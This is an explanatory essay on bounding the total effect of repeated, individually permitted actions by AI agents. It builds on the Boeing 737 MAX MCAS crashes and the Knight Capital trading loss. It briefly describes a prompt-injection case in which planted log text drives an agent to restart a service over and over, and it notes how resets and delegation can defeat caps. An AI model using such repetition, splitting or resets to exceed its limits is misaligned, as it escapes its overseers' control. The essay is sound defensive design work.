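# Limiting the total effect of repeated, individually permitted actions by AI agents

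## What cumulative authority is, and why limits on single actions leave it open

Cumulative authority is the total change an automatic system can make through all its permitted actions. It matters for AI agents because the usual controls on them check one action at a time. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Given a task, the model picks a tool, a program outside the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks again until it finishes the task or needs a person. Each request is a tool call, which may send an email, pay a bill or delete a record. An agent changes the outside world only through tool calls.

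The usual safeguard is a single-action check, a permission test that depends only on the proposed tool call and not on what the agent did before. In Brooker's example, a rule placed between the agent and its tools permits a refund if the refund agent requests it and the amount is below 500. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a coarser version in which the user marks each kind of action as always allowed, blocked or needing approval.

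Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the weakness of such checks formally. They write a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared across all agents. Ordinary access control uses only the identity and the type of action and ignores the rest, so an eight-hundredth refund gets the same decision as the first. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a case that doesn't involve money. An attacker plants text in a log, and the text repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service that it has permission to restart. Each restart passes the check, but the repeated restarts keep the service down.

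Human approval of each step can also amount to a single-action check. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call approval of the next action the most common safeguard, and they tested it with 80 volunteers in four groups. One group saw a short description of the pending action, as in a conventional prompt, and approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Another group also saw the exact details of the call, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. It still approved 39 of 120, about a third, and its median decision took 38.6 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the first group. The groups were small, and the study did not test one action repeated many times. Repetition probably makes review harder, since the prompt for refund 800 looks just like the prompt for refund 1, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune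 out repeated prompts.

### A term from control engineering

In flight control, authority is the share of a control's travel that an automatic system may command. *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002) describes US Army helicopters with two kinds of servo, the motors through which the automatic system moves the controls. One kind, the series servo, is fast, but its authority is limited to about 10% of the pilot's stick travel in either direction. If it fails and jams at one extreme, the pilot still has 90% of the control to counter it. That 90% is a recovery margin, the means of correction still available to a person or a backup system.

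The trim servo has full authority, but its designers limited its speed to about 10% of full travel per second, so a runaway servo takes around ten seconds to go from one end to the other. This protects the pilot from a sudden jolt, but it protects against the full movement only if the pilot notices and acts within those seconds. An automatic system with a small permitted step and no limit on repetition has the same kind of authority, as did MCAS, the automatic trim function of the Boeing 737 MAX.

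Writers on software security use "authority" in nearly the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the scope of resources an agent may access and effects it may produce, and a permission as one specific allowed operation. A modest permission can give an agent a great deal of authority if the agent may use it repeatedly.

### How much a single-action check lets through

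Suppose that each action has an effect of at most *e*, that the agent carries out at most *r* actions per minute, and that *T* minutes pass before somebody stops it. The most it can do is then

total effect ≤ *e* × *r* × *T*.

Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 each. It starts issuing $50 refunds on orders it should not refund, at 20 a minute, and the staff notice and stop it after 40 minutes. By then it has issued 800 refunds totaling $40,000, and every refund passed its check.

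If the system also keeps a running total of the value of executed refunds, it can refuse any refund that would take the total past a cumulative cap of $1,000. The agent then stops after 20 refunds, at the end of the first minute. The loss is $1,000 however fast the agent works, and whether staff check after 40 minutes or after a long weekend.

The formula assumes that effects add. If they compound, so that the tenth restart of a service does more damage than the first, *e* must be the largest effect any step in the series can have.

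Tightening the single-action check reduces only *e*. Lowering the limit to $25 halves the loss, but an agent can still refund $50 by asking twice. Agents differ on the other two factors from the people for whom most permission systems were built. Du and colleagues point out that access control traditionally assumed that users act at a limited rate, whereas agents act at machine speed. A clerk who needs two minutes per refund, under the same $50 limit and unnoticed for the same 40 minutes, would pay out $1,000.

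The detection delay, *T*, runs from the start of harmful repetition until someone or something stops it. A delay of forty minutes is plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But they had moved from checking actions beforehand to stopping problems already under way, which works only if *T* is short.

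Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its programming interface were irreversible. But it rated each call in isolation, so the estimate is of little use for judging their total effect. Anthropic acknowledges that this data cannot show how calls combine into longer sequences. A shop can usually correct one mistaken refund, but recovering 800 from 800 customers is much harder.

### Kinds of limit

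A count limit caps how many actions an agent can take, but not how much each one does. In the agent framework LangChain, for example, *toolCallLimitMiddleware* can stop an agent at 20 tool calls. Those calls could be 20 refunds of $50, which total $1,000, or 20 database commands that each delete a table. A count limit therefore needs to be combined with a check on each action.

A rate limit caps the amount per unit of time. In one common design, the token bucket, tokens are added to a bucket at a steady rate up to some maximum. Each action removes tokens, and an action has to wait if too few are left. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* plots the ceiling on the cumulative amount sent as a straight line that starts at the bucket's capacity and rises at the refill rate. Because the line never levels off, a rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, but the total can keep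 growing if nobody does.

A cumulative cap limits the running total in whatever unit it counts, but it doesn't limit harms that the unit doesn't measure. It also blocks legitimate actions, which the other limits do to a lesser degree. The $1,000 cap blocks the twenty-first $50 refund whether or not the customer is owed it. A shop that pays 200 refunds of $50 on a normal day has to set its cap at $10,000 or more, and a misbehaving agent can then spend that much.

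In a decaying total, past actions count for less over time. This suits effects that wear off, such as those of a drug in the body. A limit on a decaying total caps the amount in effect at any one moment, but not the lifetime sum. If half of the counted amount fades every hour, an agent with a $1,000 limit can keep paying out a little under $700 an hour indefinitely. The effect of a payment does not wear off, so a decaying total is a poor choice for refunds.

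The last kind, a margin-based limit, depends on how much recovery margin is left, regardless of how many actions the agent has taken. Suppose the refund account holds $10,000 and the shop wants to keep $8,000 in reserve for genuine claims. The agent may pay refunds as long as the balance stays at or above $8,000. If the staff pay out $1,500 themselves, the agent has $500 left to spend, although its own running total is still zero. A cumulative cap on the agent's own spending would not account for the staff's payments. A margin-based limit works only if the margin is measured correctly, and it does not cap total spending if the account is refilled. If someone tops the account back up to $10,000 every evening, the agent can pay out $2,000 every day.

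For the refund agent, at 20 requests a minute and $50 each, the worst cases come out as follows.

| Limit, in addition to the $50 check | Most it can pay in 40 minutes | Most it can pay in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Count: 20 refunds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rate: 2 refunds a minute, with a bucket of 10 | $4,500 | $144,500 |
| Cumulative cap: $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
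| Decaying total: $1,000, half fading each hour | about $1,400 | about $17,200 |
| Margin: $8,000 must remain of $10,000, no deposits or other payments | $2,000 | $2,000 |

### Resets, late counts and what happens at the limit

The flat figures in the table hold only if there is no reset, meaning any event that returns the running total to zero or otherwise restores used authority. Some resets are part of the design. LangChain keeps one count for a whole conversation and another that restarts after each message from the user. If only the second count is limited, to ten calls, a user who makes a request and then types "go on" four times allows up to fifty calls. The payment company Stripe lets businesses set card limits per purchase or per period, and according to its *Issuing spending controls*, every date-based period starts at midnight UTC. A daily cap of $1,000 on the refund agent, reset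 at midnight, would allow $2,000 in refunds in the two minutes around midnight and $30,000 over a 30-day month.

Other resets are accidental. Many systems grant permission by issuing a token, a digital pass that works once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes how a new token can carry the same permission as a used one, so that an action happens more often than its budget allows even though no token works twice. Stripe has fixed the equivalent problem for cards. A replacement card inherits the limits of the card it replaces, and a cardholder's limit covers all of that person's cards.

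Splitting the work among agents has much the same effect as a reset. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. Both obey their limit, but the user gets two items. As a remedy, they describe a shared record from which each agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. The check and the reservation happen in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item.

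A running total can also be out of date. Stripe warns that its totals may lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. At 20 refunds a minute, a 30-second lag would let through ten more refunds, or $500 over a $1,000 cap. A cap is exact only if the system updates the total before it checks the next action.

Systems also differ in what they do when an agent reaches a limit. A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft threshold only triggers a warning, a pause or a request to reconsider. LangChain's count limit can block the tool in question and let the agent continue with others, end the run, or raise an error for the surrounding program to handle. Ending the run is fairly harmless for a refund agent, but a system that is flying an aircraft or dosing a patient cannot simply stop. It needs a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour that takes over. In the engineering design called runtime assurance,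 a trusted monitor switches to the fallback before recovery becomes impossible.

### When many small decisions are safe

Limits on single actions rest on a sound intuition that if no one decision matters much, people can correct mistakes as they go. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out the conditions under which this is true. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on. In a low-stakes setting, developers need not foresee every tricky decision, because they can train on the decisions that actually come up and tolerate the early mistakes.

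In his formal version, ρ bounds how much any single decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves well from then on. The latency, *k*, is the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of the data. The goal is to finish within about ρ*k*√*N* of the total utility that an aligned system would achieve over *N* decisions. Because √*N* grows more slowly than *N*, the average loss per decision shrinks as *N* grows. But Christiano adds that the bound is meaningful only if ρ*k*, which he describes as the total damage possible before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake.

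That product is closely related to *e* × *r* × *T*, where *e* is the loss per decision and *r* × *T* is the number of decisions made before correction. In the refund case, ρ is $50 and *k* is 800, so the product is $40,000. A large retailer can treat that as low-stakes, but a shop with $30,000 in the bank can't, even if it uses the same agent and permission check. However small each decision is, the stakes are low only if people notice and correct the harm before it adds up to more than they can afford to lose.

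Noticing is the part most likely to fail. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argues that AI systems could still do enormous damage there if humans cannot understand the individual pieces. In the formula, *T* then has no upper bound, and making *e* or *r* smaller only delays the damage. A cumulative cap does not depend on anyone noticing, so it can keep losses small where detection is slow or absent, but only for the kinds of harm included in its running total.

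## The Boeing 737 MAX: a limited command that could repeat

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight control function that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner. Each time the original version activated, it moved part of the tail by a limited amount to push the nose down. It could then activate again, and nothing limited the total movement. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within 15 minutes of takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

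### What MCAS was for

Two parts of the tail control an airliner's pitch, which is how far its nose points up or down. The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the back, and the elevator is a hinged panel along its rear edge. Pulling on the control column moves the elevator and raises the nose. A motor can also tilt the whole stabiliser, but more slowly. Pilots use this movement to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its path with no force on the column. Each pilot has trim switches on the control wheel. If the stabiliser is in the wrong position, the pilot has to compensate with the elevator. The elevator can move only so far, and its unused travel is the pilot's recovery margin.

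The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage.

As the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, and they sit higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack they make the column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser nose-down, which made the column heavier to pull. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.)

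### How one activation led to the next

The original MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27° per second. The size of the command depended on the angle of attack and the aircraft's speed. Commands were smaller at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect. The maximum, at low speed, was 2.5°, which took a little over nine seconds. Once the angle of attack fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

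If the angle stayed high, MCAS stopped after one command, so on its own it had a count limit of one. But a pilot's use of the trim switches reset it, and according to the FAA an input of any length was enough. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS gave another command. Presumably the designers reasoned that a pilot who trims during a steep turn has chosen a new baseline, and that the column should feel heavy from there too. But when a sensor was stuck at a false high reading, the pilot's normal response of trimming the nose back up allowed MCAS to activate again each time. A pilot who held the nose up with the column alone would have faced only one activation.

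Each command was also an increment, a movement from wherever the stabiliser happened to be. Suppose that every activation moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees and the pilot then trims back *p* degrees. After *n* rounds, the stabiliser's distance in degrees from where it began is

*n* × (*m* − *p*).

If the pilot always trims back the full 2.5°, the stabilizer's net movement is zero after every round. If the pilot trims back only 2.25° each time, the net movement is 2.5° after ten rounds and 5° after twenty. The original software did not limit this net movement.

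Correcting an activation also took longer than the activation itself. With flaps retracted, the pilots' electric trim ran at 0.2° per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At that rate, a pilot had to hold the switch for 12.5 seconds to undo a full activation, and the next activation started five seconds later.

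### The safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, where small stabiliser movements are enough. In March 2016, Boeing decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the commands had to be larger. Press reports commonly put the earlier maximum at 0.6°, which would make the final 2.5° about four times as large.

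The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the change through the software's requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and Boeing certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C, because Boeing had judged the high-speed case more critical. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, but the rating stayed the same.

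The FAA knew little about this growth. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports a government finding that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on changes that significantly increased the system's power to lower the nose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that FAA staff could not have learned what limits MCAS had from the documents the agency did receive. The reviewers also thought a closer look would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

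Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second mildest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The rating determines how strict the requirements on the equipment are.

To check the rating, Boeing had pilots respond in a simulator while the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The tests did not simulate a false sensor reading, so they left out the other alerts it would cause. Accounts differ on how far the stabiliser moved. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered MCAS running to its maximum. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash, whose findings AirInsight reproduces, concluded that the tests never reached 2.5°. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes their finding that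 Boeing considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81°. The tests also did not include repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

Boeing expected pilots to stop a fault early. FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and MCAS moves the stabiliser only about 1.1° in four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected.

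Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activation, but "deemed it no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", as quoted in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). They reasoned that the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each activation, which means that *p* always equals *m* in the formula above. If that were so, their argument would be sound, because a twentieth activation that starts from zero is no worse than the first. But only the pilot would be keeping the total down, and would have to succeed every time. If a crew fully re-trims 95% of the time and the rounds are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of doing so in all of 20 rounds. The real chance is probably lower, since tired and distracted people tend to get worse. When pilots from the advisory board tried repeated activations in a simulator,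 they needed considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches to keep control.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing's analysis of angle-of-attack failures looked only at the worst combination, in which one side has no reading and the other has a false one. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed what a single false reading could do with MCAS installed.

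### Three flights

A false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on three flights. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

The first was the flight just before Lion Air 610, on the same aircraft with a different crew. Someone had miscalibrated the left sensor during an earlier repair, and it read about 20° higher than the right one. According to the NTSB, the crew trimmed against several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then disconnected the stabiliser's motor with the cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew used the hand-turned trim wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

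These pilots did re-trim, as Boeing had assumed, but the activations continued until the crew disconnected the motor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* cites the Indonesian finding that the aircraft's log contained no record of the continuous stick shaker or the checklist the crew had used for a runaway stabiliser. The next crew therefore started without that information.

On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air 610 had the same false reading. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. They trimmed back, but it activated again about five seconds after they finished, and they trimmed back again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps again, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but only partly countered the last few activations. The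 aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, so each round lasted at most 18 seconds on average, including the five-second pause. In the other 13 seconds, at the rates given above, MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 1.5° and the pilots could move it back. Most activations were therefore probably smaller than the full 2.5°, either because the aircraft's speed reduced the commands or because the pilots cut them short. Even so, a pilot may have held the trim switch for up to 40% of the time. Boeing's assumption held for most of the rounds, but its failure in the last few was enough to cause the crash.

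The Ethiopian crew, four months later, had more guidance, because after the first crash the FAA had ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right one soon after takeoff. The first activation lasted nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of its effect. He fully reversed the second, but the rest of the first remained. The crew then appear to have used the cutout switches.

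That stopped MCAS, but it also took away the pilots' electric trim while the stabiliser was still too far nose-down. On the previous 737 model, pilots could disconnect the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim, but the switches on the MAX cut power to the trim motor. Pilots could in principle still use the trim wheel, but Boeing's figures, which the FAA's advisory board obtained, show that turning it can take more than 50 pounds of force. The force rises with speed, and the engines were still at takeoff thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working.

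The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the trim switches about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose began to drop. All 157 people on board died.

This flight allows a rough estimate of how many uncorrected activations the elevator could counteract. Nine seconds at 0.27° per second is about 2.4°. The captain reversed part of that and all of the second activation, so before the last one the stabiliser was less than 2.4° from where it was when MCAS first acted. The last activation could add at most 2.5°, and probably added less because the aircraft was flying fast. The total was therefore under 5°, less than two full activations, and the crew could no longer hold the nose up. The number would be different at another speed or starting position. Boeing had assumed that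 pilots could hold the aircraft level with the column alone, but the Indonesian investigators found that this was not true once the uncorrected movement had built up.

### The argument over the crews

Both crews might have saved their aircraft. According to Malaysiakini's report on the Indonesian investigation, the first officer of Lion Air 610 could not quickly find a checklist or carry out tasks he should have memorised. The Ethiopian captain could have corrected the remaining trim error by holding the trim switch for about 12 seconds, at the normal trim rate, before the crew disconnected the motor. MCAS could not have interfered, since the pilots' switches override it. Lower thrust would have made the manual trim wheel easier to turn. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, the pilot and writer Albright (2019) accepts that the crash should draw attention to how the FAA certifies aircraft, but worries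 that blaming the design may obscure the need for better training. After the first crash, the FAA took the successful flight before it as evidence that an average crew could diagnose and handle the fault without prior warning.

One flight is weak evidence for that, and the crew needed several activations to recognise the problem. Neither Lion Air crew could have read about MCAS in the manual, because its description was removed from the draft in early 2016. A warning that the two sensors disagreed also did not work on their aircraft, because it depended on an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. The Ethiopian crew did disconnect the motor, but by then the stabiliser was badly out of position. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian conclusion that the assumptions about crew response proved incorrect when MCAS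 activated repeatedly.

During the work to return the aircraft to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests, so they do not settle the question.

Either better flying or a limit on the command's total effect would probably have prevented both crashes. Training can make a correct response more likely, but an airline fleet makes many flights with many different crews. If safety depends on every crew responding correctly, eventually one will fail to. The FAA similarly decided that safe flight after a stabiliser fault must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

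### The redesign

Boeing's first fixes concentrated on what activates and resets MCAS, and the FAA later asked for more. The final redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, kept the maximum of 2.5° per activation (*e* in the earlier formula for total effect). It changed what could trigger a command, how often the command could repeat and how far the stabiliser could move in total.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights were about 20° and 59°. This check doesn't limit how many times MCAS can activate or how far it can move the stabilizer in total, but it removes the main cause of false activations. The check cannot work if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, because MCAS then continues with the other sensor alone.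 If that sensor also gave a false reading, only the remaining limits would restrict the effect of MCAS.

The second change allows only one activation for each period of high angle of attack. Pilots can still pause MCAS with their trim switches, but this no longer resets it. When they let go, MCAS may use only what remains of the original command. It can activate again only after the angle falls well below the threshold and then rises above it. This limits the total to 2.5° within each high-angle period, but a faulty reading that repeatedly fell well below the threshold and rose again could start a new period each time.

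The maximum command limit covers that case. The software records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activates and compares its current position with that reference. If the difference becomes too large for the pilots to manoeuvre the aircraft with the column alone, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. This bounds the total movement, however many times MCAS has activated. The limit is close to a margin-based one, because the engineers chose the permitted distance to preserve enough elevator control. But the software does not measure the elevator's remaining travel directly, so if the aircraft were already badly out of trim when the software set its reference, the real margin would presumably be smaller than intended.

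This limit also resets. The software takes a new reference after one unbroken minute on autopilot, or after five unbroken minutes of manual flight below the angle threshold. This is much safer than the old reset, because a minute of steady autopilot flight is some evidence that the aircraft is under control. In the original design, a pilot's struggle against a false activation allowed the next one.

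The last safeguard, the cross-computer trim monitor, deals with faults inside the aircraft's two flight control computers. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. Boeing added this check after simulated hardware faults produced nose-down movement that the FAA found unacceptable. If the commands disagree for a cumulative total of one second, the monitor blocks the faulty computer and the other takes over. This shortens the detection delay and does not rely on a pilot to notice the fault. At MCAS's speed, one second allows about 0.3° of wrong movement.

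When a limit disables MCAS, a warning light comes on and the pilots carry on without it. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, though it needs MCAS to meet the rules on how the control column should feel. During the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing flew tightening turns with the whole speed trim system, which includes MCAS, switched off, and found no unsafe behaviour up to about twice the normal load on the wings. The reviewers thought the original certification tests without the system had covered too few conditions to rule out the need for flight restrictions. But on this evidence, a limit that sometimes stopped MCAS too early would have done far less harm than having no limit on its total effect.

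## Knight Capital: a trading system that lost its running total

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, had trading software with a working limit on the total it traded, whereas the original MCAS never had a limit on its total movement. Knight accidentally disabled the limit in 2005, when the software was already out of use. On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation reactivated the software. Over about 45 minutes, it traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

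### How Knight lost the count

A customer may want more shares than any one exchange has on offer. Brokers therefore use software that takes the customer's order, called the parent order, and sends smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send child orders for 300, 200 and 500. Each looks normal, and so would a fourth for 300. The software can detect that the fourth is a mistake only if it tracks how many shares it has already bought.

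At Knight, a program called SMARS did this work. One of its older functions, Power Peg, used a counting function to keep a running total of the shares that venues had filled from each parent order's child orders. Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order, which in effect gave each parent order its own cumulative cap.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS, so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could still send child orders but no longer had a working count to stop it. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

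In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

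### The 45 minutes

When the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg began sending child orders for the flagged parent orders on the eighth server, and it kept sending them no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS did not receive that information. The 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per parent order and almost 1,500 a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares.

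Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, so if few of the trades cancelled each other out, the average trade was worth about $1,660. In the earlier formula, *e* was about $1,660, *r* was about 89,000 trades a minute and *T* was 45 minutes. A limit on the size of single orders would not have helped, because a $1,660 trade is ordinary.

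The effects probably also compounded. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight was presumably pushing prices against itself, so its later trades were on worse terms than its earlier ones.

Staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders began to activate it there too. Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

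### Why Knight's own limits did not act

Knight checked orders for errors in several systems, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed these checks. The SEC noted in its order that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison would have replaced the count that Power Peg had lost.

Knight also limited the price of each order to 9.5% above the best offer for purchases and 9.5% below the best bid for sales. This check applied to each order's price separately, so any number of trades at normal prices could pass it. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction.

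The most relevant limit applied to Knight's 33 Account. Among other things, this account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, including Power Peg's surplus trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds purchases and short sales together instead of letting them offset each other. This was sensible, because a limit on the net position would have been much weaker. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only about $350 million at the end. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If all the unwanted positions went into the account, it finished at more than 3,000 times its limit.

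Knight relied on staff watching a monitor called PMON to notice such a breach. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened. But PMON showed positions only after the trades, and it did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It sent no automatic alerts and could not stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

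Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, a Knight system had sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and identified the faulty function with the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff did not use them to diagnose the problem even after trading began.

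Knight did use automatic limits elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses or profits exceeded a limit. In October 2011, another desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system to stop offering prices after a single trade, but did not consider whether other systems needed a similar limit.

The SEC's order says that a second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken count. Both would have taken little effort, but each guards against only one mistake. A limit on the total would have worked whatever caused the surplus orders.

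### The US rule on totals

The law already required Knight to have such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires brokers to prevent orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate", for each customer and for the broker itself. A separate clause requires them to reject erroneous orders, which covers orders outside set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

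The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that these controls must be automatic and act before an order reaches an exchange. PMON could do neither. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that sending an order and then quickly cancelling it is not enough, because the exchange might execute it first.

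The rule also covers customers who trade on several exchanges. Suppose a broker sets a total limit of $1 million for a customer who uses five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 on each exchange, but may not raise one of these limits because the customer has not used the others. This keeps the total within $1 million without communication between the exchanges, but a customer who trades on only one exchange can use only a fifth of the total limit. A shared record, like the one Zhou and Zhang propose for AI agents, would let the customer use the full limit on any exchange, but it must stay up to date everywhere.

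Only the broker may change the limits, since a customer who could change them would be policing itself. After a limit has blocked an order, the broker may raise the limit when appropriate, but must follow its procedures and record the reasons. The rule leaves the size of the limit to the broker's judgement. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists common failures, including unreasonable thresholds and inadequate procedures for ensuring that temporary increases expire. Some firms also rely on separate control systems without considering the total across them.

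Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Counting orders sent or orders filled

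A limit on total trading can count orders when the firm sends them or when an exchange fills them. While the SEC was drafting its rule, a commenter asked it to count only filled orders. Under that proposal, a broker would block new orders and cancel open ones after the filled orders had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast system can build up a large exposure quickly.

Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Suppose a firm trading at that rate has a $10 million limit that counts only filled orders, and reports of filled orders arrive four seconds late. The firm will exceed its limit by about $10 million. It can avoid this by counting orders when it sends them. Power Peg originally counted filled shares, so even when the count worked, it could presumably have overshot if some child orders were still open when the parent order became full. A spending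 cap on an AI agent can likewise count payments either when they are requested or when they are completed.

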